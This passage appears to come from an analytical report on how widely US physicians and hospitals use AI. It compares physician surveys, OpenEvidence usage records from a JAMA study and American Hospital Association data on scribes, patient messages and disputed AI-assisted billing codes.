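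### Surveys by other sponsors

Wolters Kluwer's 2026 survey produced some of the highest figures. *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that when asked "How frequently do you use GenAI at work?", 52% of doctors answered daily, 22% weekly, and 9% never. The share using AI at work at least weekly rose from 38% in 2025 to 74% in 2026.

Offcall, a company that gives doctors salary information, surveyed 1,000 physicians in 106 specialties in October, apparently of 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach* reported that 67% of them used AI tools daily in their practice and nearly 90% at least weekly. *Survey* (2026), from the medical reference app epocrates, found that about seven in ten of 519 clinicians used AI at work. Use was lower in a HealthLink Dimensions survey described in Medical Economics' *How physicians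 are really using AI in 2025* (2025), where 59% of physicians used AI tools and 41% used none.

The academic survey, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, covered 335 health professionals, about two-thirds of them attending physicians. *Doctors distrust tech companies to regulate clinical AI* (Yesil, 2026) reports that about 63% used large language models or planned to, so the share already using them was lower. The researchers had no AI product to sell, but they recruited through a mailing list about health innovation, and 78% of respondents practiced in the Northeast.

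The most recent figure covers only primary care. Elation Health, which sells EHR software to primary care practices, surveyed clinicians in the fall of 2026. *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent* (Yesil, 2026) reports that daily AI use had risen to 75%, from 45% in mid-2025.

| Sponsor | Who answered | When | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | 1,342 physicians | January–February 2026 | Ticked at least one of 17 uses in their practice | 72% |
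| Doximity | About 1,800 members in 15 specialties | March–April 2025 | "Currently using AI" in their practice | 47% |
| Doximity | About 1,400 members in 15 specialties | November 2025–January 2026 | "Currently using AI" in their practice | 63% |
| Doximity | Physicians | Published August 2026 | Use AI at least weekly for clinical or administrative work | 66% |
| Doximity | Physicians | Published November 2026 | Use AI daily | Over 50% |
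| Wolters Kluwer | Doctors, in a survey that also covered nurses and patients | 2026 | Use generative AI at work | 52% daily, 74% at least weekly, 91% at all |
| Offcall | 1,000 physicians | October, apparently 2025 | Use AI tools in their practice | 67% daily, nearly 90% at least weekly |
| epocrates | 519 clinicians | Published April 2026 | Use AI at work | About 70% |
| HealthLink Dimensions | Physicians | 2025 | Use any AI tool | 59% |
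| Academic researchers | 335 health professionals | Published 2026 | Use large language models or plan to | 63% |
| Elation Health | Primary care clinicians | Fall 2026 | Use AI daily | 75% |

### How the questions change the answer

Doximity's figure of 63% is lower than Wolters Kluwer's 91%, even though Doximity asked about AI in general and Wolters Kluwer asked only about generative AI. Other things being equal, the broader question should have drawn the higher figure, because every doctor who uses generative AI uses AI.

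Doctors who use AI only occasionally probably account for much of the difference. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, they made up 17% of all doctors (the 91% who used generative AI at all minus the 74% who used it at least weekly). In Doximity's second round, they made up about 1%, since 98% of users used AI every week. Doximity's survey probably missed many occasional users. A doctor who looks something up twice a month is likely to answer no when asked whether she is "currently using" AI, but can answer accurately when asked how often she uses it.

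The gap between the two surveys narrows as the definition of use gets stricter, from 28 percentage points for any use to 12 for weekly use and five for daily use. Doctors evidently disagree about whether occasional use makes them users, and they don't have to decide this when asked about daily use. They may still misremember how often they use a tool, but usage logs would record it directly.

The AMA's list of uses probably identifies some AI users whom Doximity's question misses. A doctor who relies on translation software may not think of it as AI until she sees "translation" on a list of AI uses. The two surveys agree much more closely on individual tasks than on the total. In Doximity's second round, 35% used AI to search the literature and 29% used scribes or other voice-based documentation tools. The AMA found 39% for research summaries, and 28% and 30% for its two answers on documentation.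 The tasks don't correspond exactly, but these differences are all smaller than the nine-point difference between the totals.

The AMA's and Doximity's trends on research also match. If the AMA's figure rose at a steady pace from 13% in November 2024 to 39% in January 2026, it would have passed 22% in April 2025. Doximity found 22% for literature search in March and April of that year.

HIT Consultant reported that 57% of physicians in a survey by Inlightened, a healthcare research company, used AI for tasks such as ambient listening, documentation and billing. Giving examples like these in a question can lower the share of physicians who say they use AI as well as raise it, since a doctor who only reads AI summaries of research might not think the description applies to her.

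#### One doctor, several answers

Suppose a family doctor checks a guideline with ChatGPT on her own phone about twice a month, doesn't know whether her clinic's EHR includes any AI, and would like to use AI more. The sponsors of these surveys would classify her differently.

| Sponsor | Her likely answer | Does she count as a user? |
|---|---|---|
| AMA | Ticks research summaries | Yes, in both the 72% and the 81% |
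| Doximity, winter 2025–26 | Not using AI, but interested | No, though the 94% includes her |
| Doximity, August 2026 | Less than weekly | No |
| Wolters Kluwer | Less than weekly | In the 91%, but not the 74% |
| Academic researchers | Uses large language models | Yes |

Dr. Reyes might also not consider two searches a month "incorporated" into her practice. She could then choose the unsure option on the AMA's question because of the EHR, and she would count toward the 81% but not the 72%.

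If she started using an AI scribe at every visit, all five would count her.

Doximity's phrase "in your practice" could mean a doctor's own work or the clinic that employs her. If it means the clinic, a private ChatGPT account on her phone might not count. Wolters Kluwer's "at work" is clearer. Users in the HealthLink Dimensions survey named ChatGPT more often than any other tool, so that survey's 59% evidently includes users of general chatbots.

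The AMA and Wolters Kluwer both asked separately about AI use outside work. In the AMA's survey, 77% of doctors used AI this way at least weekly, as did 82% in Wolters Kluwer's.

### Who answered

Offcall's figure for daily use was 20 points higher than Doximity's, although the two surveys took place at about the same time if Offcall's dates from 2025. Both measured daily use, so wording can't explain the gap, and with 1,000 respondents, sampling error explains only a few points of it. Offcall probably reached doctors who were keener on AI.

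Doximity warns that its findings may not apply to physicians in general. It did not require respondents to have any experience with AI, which should have helped keep non-users in the sample, but its 15 specialties leave out general surgery, radiology, anesthesiology and emergency medicine. Surgeons use AI somewhat less than other doctors. Today's Hospitalist's *How physicians think AI will boost productivity, compensation* gives the August figures as 58% for surgeons and 66% for primary care doctors. But if surgeons had made up 13% of Doximity's sample, as they did of the AMA's, and used AI eight points less than the rest, the overall figure would have been only about one point lower.

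Age makes more difference. In August, 73% of doctors in their 30s used AI at least weekly, compared with 66% in their 40s, 59% in their 50s and 52% in their 60s. If a fifth of a survey's respondents were in their 60s instead of their 30s, its total would therefore be about four points lower. The March report showed much smaller differences, with 57% of doctors in their 30s and 40s using AI and 55% of those in their 50s. But those figures cover any current use, so younger and older doctors may differ more in how often they use AI than in whether they use it.

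### What the sponsors sell

Most of the companies have a commercial reason to report that doctors are using AI. Doximity sells an AI suite that more than 190 health systems had bought by November, up from 165 a quarter earlier (Landi, 2026, *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*). Doximity competes with OpenEvidence in AI search, and Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity bets big on hospital adoption of enterprise AI* reports that the two are suing each other. The same article reports that Wolters Kluwer sells a rival product, a generative AI version of its medical reference UpToDate. Wolters Kluwer had also become Doximity's partner by November.

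A sponsor can also benefit from findings about problems. Landi reported on November 9 that Doximity expects tighter hospital rules on AI to help its sales. Three days later, Doximity published its finding that few doctors have clear rules on AI at work. The finding may be accurate, but the choice of subject suited the company.

The sponsors' interests do not explain the differences in reported use very well. Doximity has about as much to gain from a high number as any other sponsor, but its winter figure is nine percentage points below the AMA's.

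### Accuracy and other concerns

In Doximity's survey, 71% of respondents named the accuracy and reliability of AI's output among their greatest barriers or concerns. It was the top concern in every age group and in all 15 specialties, and pediatricians chose it most often, at 78%. The next most common concerns were legal and regulatory uncertainty, at 48%, and ethics, at 42%, according to TechTarget.

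The AMA and Doximity surveys both show that doctors want AI to be reliable, but they provide no good evidence on whether accuracy or privacy worries doctors more, because their questions differed. Patient privacy appears to be the leading worry in the AMA's results, but the AMA asked whether AI will help or harm particular parts of medicine, while Doximity explicitly listed accuracy as a reason to hesitate. When the AMA asked what would lead doctors to adopt a tool, validation of its safety and efficacy ranked first, with 88% rating it important.

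Other surveys found similar levels of worry about errors. In the academic survey that Yesil summarized, 76% of respondents feared critical errors in decisions and 73% worried about bias in the algorithms. More respondents valued language models for literature reviews (73%) than supported their use in clinical decisions (57%).

Doubts about accuracy don't seem to keep many doctors from using AI. In the epocrates survey, 82% of all clinicians cited a lack of trust in AI, as did 89% of those who use it. If seven in ten respondents were users, only about two-thirds of non-users did. Perhaps people who use AI see more of its mistakes.

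The November survey has some evidence for that. *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit* (Yesil, 2026), which evidently summarizes the same Doximity results, reported that three in four physicians had caught errors in AI output and that 81% found AI helpful for learning new clinical information. The first figure measures experience rather than worry, but it doesn't distinguish a doctor who caught one trivial error all year from one who finds a wrong dose every week, and it leaves out errors that nobody caught.

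Few doctors have clear rules for using AI. In Doximity's March report, only 8% of respondents called their institution's process for AI decisions clear and said they understood its policies, while 47% described the process as "still evolving". By November, 28% of physicians reported clear policies. The rise may be real, but the 8% figure is based on a stricter test, since it counts only respondents who both found the process clear and understood the policies. In a late 2025 Wolters Kluwer survey, 32% of physician assistants had clear workplace guidelines, according to Physicians Practice (2026).

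The August survey also has early evidence on the worry that employers will claim the time AI saves, which the AMA's burnout questions left open. Healthcare Dive's *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (2026) reported that a fifth of doctors already faced higher productivity expectations because of AI, and 42% were concerned they would in the future.

Many physicians have mixed feelings about AI. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Use Among Physicians Has Doubled, AMA Survey Finds* reports that 56% of the state's physicians expected AI to have both positive and negative effects, according to the association's own 2025 survey. The AMA's comparable figure is the 40% who were equally excited and concerned. That is a stricter measure, since a doctor can expect some harm from AI and still be mostly excited about it.

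### How well the AMA's January figures have held up

Every sponsor that published comparable figures for two dates found a large rise in physicians' AI use. Doximity's figure rose by 16 points in about eight and a half months, or 1.9 points a month, and the AMA's share of doctors naming a use rose by 1.7 points a month between its last two rounds. Wolters Kluwer's figure for weekly use rose by 36 points from 2025 to 2026, which is so steep that a different mix of respondents may have contributed.

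The surveys agree less on the level of use than on the trend. Around the start of 2026, roughly 60% to 75% of the doctors who answered surveys were using AI in their practice regularly enough to count as use, and about half used it every day. The AMA's 72% is toward the upper end of that range. Agreement among voluntary surveys is only moderately reassuring, because doctors who like AI may be more willing to answer any of them, which would make every figure too high. The trend is more reliable, since that bias would have to have grown quickly to produce rises of this size.

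As of December 2026, the AMA's figures are probably too low. Doximity's estimate of the share of doctors using AI daily rose from about 47% in the winter to "more than half" in November, which could be a small rise or a large one. The change looks bigger in primary care. By the March report's figures, about 51% of family doctors used AI daily, averaged over its two rounds (58% used AI, and 88% of those used it daily). That is fairly close to Elation Health's figure of 45% for mid-2025, which had risen to 75% by late 2026.

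If the share of doctors naming at least one use of AI had kept rising at the AMA's earlier pace, it would have reached about 89% by the end of November. That is probably too high, because growth tends to slow as fewer non-users remain. Doximity's August figure for weekly use, 66% in a sample that included surgeons, was also only four points above the winter figure. If the AMA repeated its question today, the share would most likely be between the high 70s and the high 80s. The AMA's 39% for research summaries is probably the most out of date, since that use was growing fastest in January.

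## Usage records from an AI search tool for clinicians

Surveys depend on what doctors remember and on what they think counts as use. A software company's records avoid both problems because they contain the questions doctors typed and the dates. On October 15, 2026, JAMA published a study by Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues that used records from OpenEvidence, the AI search tool for clinicians, from January 2024 to June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that about 950,000 American clinicians sent OpenEvidence 270 million queries in that time. The number of monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265.

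The AMA's journals, including JAMA, license their content to OpenEvidence. Three of the study's authors also work for the company, as Jeannot (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence*, a Swiss doctor's summary of the study. Researchers at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the work, with federal funding. Their physician count is well below the one OpenEvidence advertises, which is some reassurance that the company did not dictate the results.

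### How OpenEvidence works and who pays for it

A clinician types a question in ordinary language and can include a patient's age, illnesses and current drugs. The software searches a collection of medical literature, and a large language model writes a short answer from the results, with links to the references. *OpenEvidence*, a librarians' review of the product, contrasts these ordinary-language questions with the keyword or concept searches that most medical databases require. Typical questions concern drug doses, interactions, side effects and alternative treatments.

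The main attraction of AI search tools is speed. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) describes a 2022 study of 31 family and other generalist physicians, in which online resources could answer 93% of clinical questions. But 32% of the questions took more than five minutes to answer, which is too long when a patient is waiting.

OpenEvidence is free for verified clinicians. American doctors sign up with the ID number the federal government issues to licensed providers, and ads from drug and medical-device companies fund the service, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). Doctors see the ads while they are deciding what to prescribe. Investors valued OpenEvidence at $12 billion in May 2026, up from $1 billion a year earlier. The company withdrew from the European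 Union that spring.

The agreement with the AMA's journals runs for several years and covers the full text and multimedia of 13 titles, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. Doctors can also earn credit in the AMA's continuing education system by reviewing questions they have put to the tool, according to another product review titled *OpenEvidence*.

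### Who uses it and how often

The study counted 952,008 verified clinicians, of whom 556,200 were physicians. The physicians sent 172.1 million queries, or 63.5% of the total, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an Austrian trade-press article. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants, pharmacists and other health professionals sent the rest.

OpenEvidence's records show how often doctors use AI at work, which the AMA's 2026 report does not. Physicians sent an average of 37.1 queries in each month they were active, or nearly two per working day. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants sent 44.5. About 90% of active users came back the following month, so most were no longer just trying it out.

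Two queries a day is a small share of the questions that come up in a clinic. Common Sense Family Doctor also describes a study from around 2000 in which researchers watched 103 family physicians for two half-days each and recorded 1,101 questions, or about 11 per doctor. The doctors looked for answers to 36% of them. If doctors today have as many questions, the average physician on OpenEvidence uses it for about one in six. The share may be lower, since one clinical problem can take several queries.

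Use varied widely among doctors. The researchers divided each group's share of use by its share of the workforce, so a ratio of 2 means twice as much use as the group's size would predict. Yesil (2026), in *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions*, gives these ratios.

| Group of physicians | Use relative to share of workforce |
|---|---|
| Within ten years of graduation | 2.54 |
| Residents and fellows | 1.84 |
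| Oncology and hematology | 2.00 |
| Internal medicine | 1.88 |
| Family medicine | 1.80 |
| Radiology | 0.24 |
| Orthopedics | 0.24 |
| Ophthalmology | 0.23 |

A high ratio could mean that more of a group's doctors use the tool, that each user asks more questions, or both. The AMA's single figure for research summaries covers all specialties and career stages, so it doesn't show any differences between them. Because residents and recent graduates use the tool heavily, the editorial published with the study asked whether such summaries strengthen learning or let young doctors skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning, which is part of the debate over skill loss.

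### What doctors ask

The researchers used a large language model to label the queries by clinical purpose and topic because there were 271 million, too many for people to read. Gesund.at reports that the analysis covered 38.8 million queries. Sampling error is negligible with that many, but a larger sample doesn't make the labels more accurate. For example, a question about the next step for a patient with a new irregular heartbeat could reasonably be labeled as diagnosis or treatment.

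The model labeled 51.9% of queries as clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of all queries, diagnosis 13.9% and drug information 14.1%. These three categories total 61.1%, so most of the drug information queries must fall outside the 51.9%. A doctor who looks up a dose is often about to prescribe the drug, so the share of queries that relate to a patient's care is probably higher than 51.9%. Other queries were about general medical knowledge, guidelines, teaching materials or paperwork such as appeals to insurers.

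The 13.9% is a share of queries, so it isn't directly comparable with the AMA's 17% for assistive diagnosis, which is a share of doctors. At 37.1 queries a month, it works out to about five diagnostic questions per active physician, though heavy users may account for many of them. Even so, a good number of doctors who ask a chatbot what might be causing a patient's symptoms probably ticked "summaries of medical research" in the AMA's survey but not "assistive diagnosis." The 17% may therefore understate how many doctors use AI to help with a diagnosis.

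Many queries were about topics outside the doctor's own specialty. The share ranged from 35% for oncologists to 88% for emergency physicians, and 70% of surgeons' queries were on nonsurgical topics. Jena told Harvard Medical School that doctors are often using AI "in areas where they don't have specific expertise". That fairly describes a surgeon asking how to adjust a patient's insulin, but it fits emergency physicians less well. Their job includes treating heart attacks, strokes and poisonings, and questions about these could count as other specialties' topics, which probably explains much of the 88%.

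A quick answer helps doctors most when a question is outside their field. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out that doctors are also least able to recognize a wrong answer to such questions.

### The company's larger figures

OpenEvidence told NBC News that about 65% of American doctors, or roughly 650,000, actively use its service, and that they used it in almost 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* repeats the claim. But the JAMA study found only 556,200 physicians who had used it at any time in the 30 months to June.

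The company may have counted other clinicians as doctors, since its figure of 650,000 is close to the study's total for all professions, which reached 703,265 active users in June. The "encounters" may be queries, since June's users averaged 39.5 queries each, or about 27.8 million in total. Many of those queries were not about a particular patient.

*MMS Corporate Supporter*, a sponsor page from the Massachusetts Medical Society, makes the even larger claim that a majority of American physicians use OpenEvidence daily, on average. A majority would be more than 500,000 doctors. But if physicians made up the same share of active users in June as they did of all users (58.4%), about 411,000 of them used it at least once that month.

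### Testing the AMA's 39%

In January 2026, 39% of the AMA's respondents reported using AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care. OpenEvidence mainly does this kind of work, so its usage records are a way to check the survey result that doesn't depend on who answers surveys. The published accounts of the study give monthly totals only for the first and last months, but they contain enough information to estimate the total for January 2026.

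Physicians sent 172.1 million queries at 37.1 per active month, which makes about 4.6 million active months in all:

172.1 million ÷ 37.1 ≈ 4.64 million.

This total limits how fast use could have grown. If the number of active physicians rose in a straight line to 411,000 in June 2026, it must have started near zero in the late summer of 2024 for the monthly counts to add up to 4.64 million. It would have reached about 316,000 in January 2026. The company's figures imply a total of about one million American physicians (650,000 ÷ 0.65), so about 32% of them would have been active on OpenEvidence that month.

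A curve that starts slowly and steepens gives about 30% for January. If growth had slowed by the spring, the January figure would be higher, but it is very unlikely to have exceeded June's 41%. A reasonable estimate is that about a third of physicians used OpenEvidence in the month of the AMA's survey.

That is close to 39%, and several differences between the two measures could explain the rest:

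- **Other tools.** A doctor who gets research summaries only from ChatGPT is in the AMA's 39% but not in OpenEvidence's records. In a press release, OpenEvidence (2026) publicized a study by Stanford and Harvard researchers in which 101 physicians could choose their own AI tools. They used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of responses and all other outside AI in 19.8%, OpenEvidence reported. If doctors behave similarly at work, the records miss nearly half of such use.
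- **Occasional use.** A doctor who last asked a question in December was not active in January but could still have ticked the box.
- **The wording of the survey.** The AMA asked which uses doctors "incorporate into your practice", and the AMA's executive summary describes the 39% as using summaries "within workflows". A doctor who tried OpenEvidence once in January would be active in the records but might not tick the box. The 90% return rate suggests that there were few of these.
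- **Other purposes.** The records count a doctor who only drafted an insurance appeal, which isn't a research summary.
- **Who answered.** The AMA's median respondent had practiced for 20 years after residency, while OpenEvidence is most popular with recent graduates. Among doctors like the AMA's respondents, the share on OpenEvidence was probably below a third, so other tools or unusually keen respondents must account for more of the 39%.

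The AMA's survey lasted only 19 days, so timing matters little for its January estimates. It matters a great deal for anyone now citing the survey's finding that 39% of physicians used any AI tool for research summaries. By June, about 41% of physicians were active on OpenEvidence alone.

OpenEvidence's records can show that a survey figure is too low but not that it is too high, because doctors can also use other tools. The records do reduce the concern that the AMA's survey greatly overstated use because too many AI enthusiasts responded. If the true share of doctors using AI to look things up had been 15% or 20%, a single tool could not have had a third of the profession as active users.

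The records also support the AMA's finding that this use grew quickly. Between its surveys of late 2024 and early 2026, the share of physicians using research summaries rose by 26 percentage points. The same two growth curves put OpenEvidence's share of physicians at roughly 5% to 7% in November 2024, which would mean a rise of about 25 points by January 2026. The 2024 figure is less certain than the later one because it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. But growth on this scale can't have come from doctors realizing they had been using AI all along, since each had to sign up and type a question.

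The records are much less informative about the AMA's headline figures. They show that at least a third of physicians were using some AI in January, which is compatible with 72%, 81% or considerably lower numbers.

### Whether the answers are right

The study did not measure whether the answers were accurate or how they affected patients. It also couldn't distinguish questions asked during a visit from those asked the day before in preparation. In the accompanying editorial, quoted by Common Sense Family Doctor, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross wrote that "engagement is not evidence of patient benefit".

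Other researchers have tested the answers, mostly on a small scale. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found 11 early evaluations. OpenEvidence did not invent citations, a well-known fault of general chatbots, and it did best on questions that guidelines cover. Its accuracy varied in complex cases, and it sometimes misinterpreted a study that it had cited correctly, an error that a doctor would miss by checking only that the reference exists.

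In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries ran standard searches on ten common conditions and rated about 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate. The figure for comprehensiveness was 73%. The clinicians also wrote the study, and common conditions are an easier test than rare ones.

Medication questions may be riskier. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes errors including a dangerously high dose and misread research. These examples don't give an error rate, but even a low one would matter because one query in seven is for drug information. Jeannot notes that most published evaluations have tested diagnosis and exam-style questions rather than medication questions.

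General chatbots may also do better than the specialized tool. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, in a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone. Two of the tests were MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and HealthBench, which OpenAI created. General models may have seen exam questions in training, so the researchers ruled out memorized answers by adding 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three doctors graded each answer without knowing which system had written it, though they may still have favored the general models' more fluent writing.

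OpenEvidence objected to the use of HealthBench and MedQA, but it also promotes its own MedQA results. In September 2026, it announced that its Darwin model had achieved the first perfect score on that test (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). The company released three new models for clinicians at the same time, so earlier evaluations tested older versions.

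In its July press release, OpenEvidence offered a different defense, that physicians "do not return to tools that fail them". The 90% return rate fits that argument, and doctors would surely abandon a tool whose answers were obviously bad. But they can only react to errors they notice, and many of their questions are about fields outside their expertise.

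## Hospital data on the rollout of generative AI

The AMA's survey and OpenEvidence's records cover what individual clinicians do. The best source on what hospitals have installed is the technology survey that the American Hospital Association, a trade group, sends them every year. Each hospital's chief executive passes it to whoever knows most about the hospital's software. The federal health IT office funds the survey, and the office's researchers publish analyses of the answers.

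Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI. The AMA's figure is also 81%, but it counts doctors, and the match is a coincidence. The hospital figures also have a firmer basis, because about 55% of hospitals responded and the researchers weighted the answers to represent all nonfederal acute care hospitals in the US.

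But a hospital counts as a user whether every doctor there has an AI scribe or one clinic is trying one out on ten doctors. About half of the hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and each counts as much as a large teaching hospital. Since large hospitals are more likely to use AI, the share of hospital doctors whose hospital uses generative AI is probably above 77%.

### Growth between 2024 and 2025

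Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analyzed the previous year's answers.

| Share of hospitals using generative AI | April–September 2024 | April–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated with the EHR | 31.5% | 61% |
| Not integrated with the EHR | not reported | 68% |
| Either | not reported | 77% |

Only the first row can be compared with 2024. Richwine and colleagues wrote that the 77% was more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure left out tools outside the EHR. Use within the EHR nearly doubled.

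They also wrote that adoption "far exceeded projections" from the year before. In 2024, another 24.7% of hospitals planned to add generative AI to their EHR within a year, which would have brought the total to 56%. Actual adoption was 61%, only five points higher. Hospitals predicted their own adoption much better than the doctors in the AMA's survey predicted theirs, perhaps because hospitals have often already budgeted for what they plan to install in the next year.

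The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept the AI questions in this year's questionnaire. If the analysis takes as long as it did last time, the results will appear in late 2027. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reported on a smaller survey that already covers 2026, in which 75% of 120 health systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. Those figures are lower than the hospital association's partly because each system counts once, even if it has 40 hospitals.

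### Size, ownership and location

In 2024, hospitals in a larger system were more than twice as likely as independent ones to have generative AI in their EHR.

| Type of hospital | Using it in 2024 | Planning to within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 34.4% | 30.1% |
| 400 beds or more | 42.4% | 32.8% |
| Nonprofit | 41.1% | 20.8% |
| State or local government | 16.9% | 19.6% |
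| For-profit | 6.5% | 51.4% |
| Urban | 35.5% | 28.9% |
| Rural | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| Part of a multihospital system | 38.5% | 29.2% |
| Independent | 16.3% | 15.0% |

Richwine and colleagues compared otherwise similar hospitals using data for 2025, and counted generative AI both inside and outside the EHR. Large hospitals were about 9 percentage points more likely to use it than small ones, and nonprofits were 5 points more likely than government hospitals. For-profit hospitals no longer trailed government ones. Many for-profit hospitals belong to chains, so a single purchase can add dozens of hospitals to the count.

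Urban and rural hospitals that were otherwise alike showed no clear difference in their rollout of generative AI. Rural hospitals may still lag overall because they are more often small and independent.

Adoption of generative AI differed most by EHR system. Hospitals that used Epic, the leading EHR, were 20 percentage points more likely to have generative AI than similar hospitals with other systems.

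### Predictive AI

The hospital surveys separately count predictive AI, which estimates how likely something is, such as a patient developing sepsis or missing an appointment. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reported that 66% of hospitals had it in their EHR in 2023 and 71% in 2024. In 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI of any kind, and by then generative AI was more common.

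Only 57% had predictive AI in their EHR in 2025, down from 71%, but it is unlikely that so many hospitals removed it. Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that answered "don't know". Everson and colleagues included them, and their 2024 figures add up to 68.5%, so the exclusion explains only two or three points of the drop. The 2025 questionnaire covered tools outside the EHR separately, so some hospitals may have reclassified their older tools as outside it. If they did the same with generative AI, the 61% is too low and growth since 2024 was faster than it appears.

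### Scribes and draft messages

The AI scribe is the most common use of AI in hospitals, generative or predictive.

| Use of generative AI in 2025 | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Ambient AI scribes | 73% |
| Suggesting billing codes from the chart | 45% |
| Drafting patient portal messages | 42% |
| Writing discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
| Summarizing charts when nurses change shifts | 33% |
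| Chatbots for patients | 32% |
| Writing requests for insurers' approval | 30% |
| Summarizing charts when patients arrive from elsewhere | 26% |

Far fewer doctors than hospitals report these uses. A few months later, 19% of the AMA's respondents used AI to draft replies to patients, and about 30% used it for each of the two kinds of documentation that a scribe can produce. Many of them work outside hospitals, so the gap doesn't measure how many tools go unused, but it shows that the 73% can't be read as the share of doctors with a scribe.

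Hospitals have good reason to want help with patient messages. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an analysis in which patient messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. Patients who wrote sent an average of 5.4 messages a year, up from 2.2. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from about the same number of patients writing more often.

#### Named health systems

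Health systems' announcements of AI scribe rollouts tend to describe how much of the organization a contract covers, not how many clinicians use the tool. The University of Kansas Health System's agreement with the scribe company Abridge covered more than 140 locations. UPMC, a large system based in Pittsburgh, extended Abridge from a partial rollout to the whole organization. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago put Microsoft's DAX Copilot inside its Epic electronic health record, and the announcement mentioned better financial results and a better experience for doctors and patients.

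The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's members in Northern California, reported in early 2026 that AI scribes had saved its physicians about 15,791 hours of documentation, according to Garewal. 84% of physicians saw a positive effect on communication, and 82% were more satisfied with their work. Garewal doesn't give the number of physicians, so the time saved per physician is unclear. It would be about 16 hours each for 1,000 physicians, or about three hours each for 5,000.

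### Billing codes and the dispute with insurers

Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it to simplify or automate billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, the fastest growth of any use. The share of all hospitals doing so rose from about 24% to 43% over the same period and reached 53% in 2025. These tools might, for example, predict which patients will pay. The 45% of hospitals that use generative AI to suggest billing codes are at the center of a dispute with insurers.

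Insurers usually pay for a hospital stay according to its diagnosis-related group, a category based on the patient's main condition and treatment. Many categories have a higher-priced version for patients with complications or other illnesses. Adding a secondary diagnosis such as anemia to the claim can move the stay into that version, even if the care was the same. An AI scribe can record more detail about each patient, and coding software can then search the whole chart for diagnoses that a human coder would have missed.

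#### What the insurers found

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed hospital claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. Its authors work for or with Blue Health Intelligence, the insurers' data company. They estimated that more intensive coding, without more care, caused about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024.

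The main example is anemia from blood loss after childbirth. In the hospitals where this diagnosis grew most, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity stays, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the other hospitals, it rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. About half of the rise in the first group therefore only brought those hospitals level with the others.

The flat transfusion rate doesn't show whether the new diagnoses were wrong. If hospitals had been overlooking mild anemia and then began to record it, diagnoses would also have risen without more transfusions. The Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA, 2026) quoted a provider expert who attributed the increase to more accurate documentation.

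An audit gives better evidence of overcoding. A Blue Cross plan reviewed charts at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria, which is hard to explain as better documentation. But the system was one of the most extreme in the country, and the auditor was an insurer that would have to pay the bills.

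#### Whether AI was the cause

The insurers' researchers did not know which hospitals used AI. They inferred that it played a role because coding rose as the tools spread. Their quarterly figures, which compare the tenth of hospitals where complex cases grew most with all the others, provide a simple check on this inference. The table averages those figures over each 12-month period.

| Share of stays coded as complex | Tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth | Other hospitals |
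|---|---|---|
| April 2022–March 2023 | 48.7% | 52.3% |
| April 2023–March 2024 | 53.3% | 52.9% |
| April 2024–March 2025 | 57.4% | 53.6% |

Wennberg and colleagues treat the first year as a baseline from before hospitals adopted much AI. If AI were the main cause, growth should have sped up as more hospitals installed it. But in the fast-growing group, complex cases rose by 4.6 points from the first year to the second and by 4.1 from the second to the third. AI may have prolonged a rise that would otherwise have ended, but the timing is weak evidence that AI started the rise. The researchers also cite studies that found the same pattern in the 2010s, when humans did the coding.

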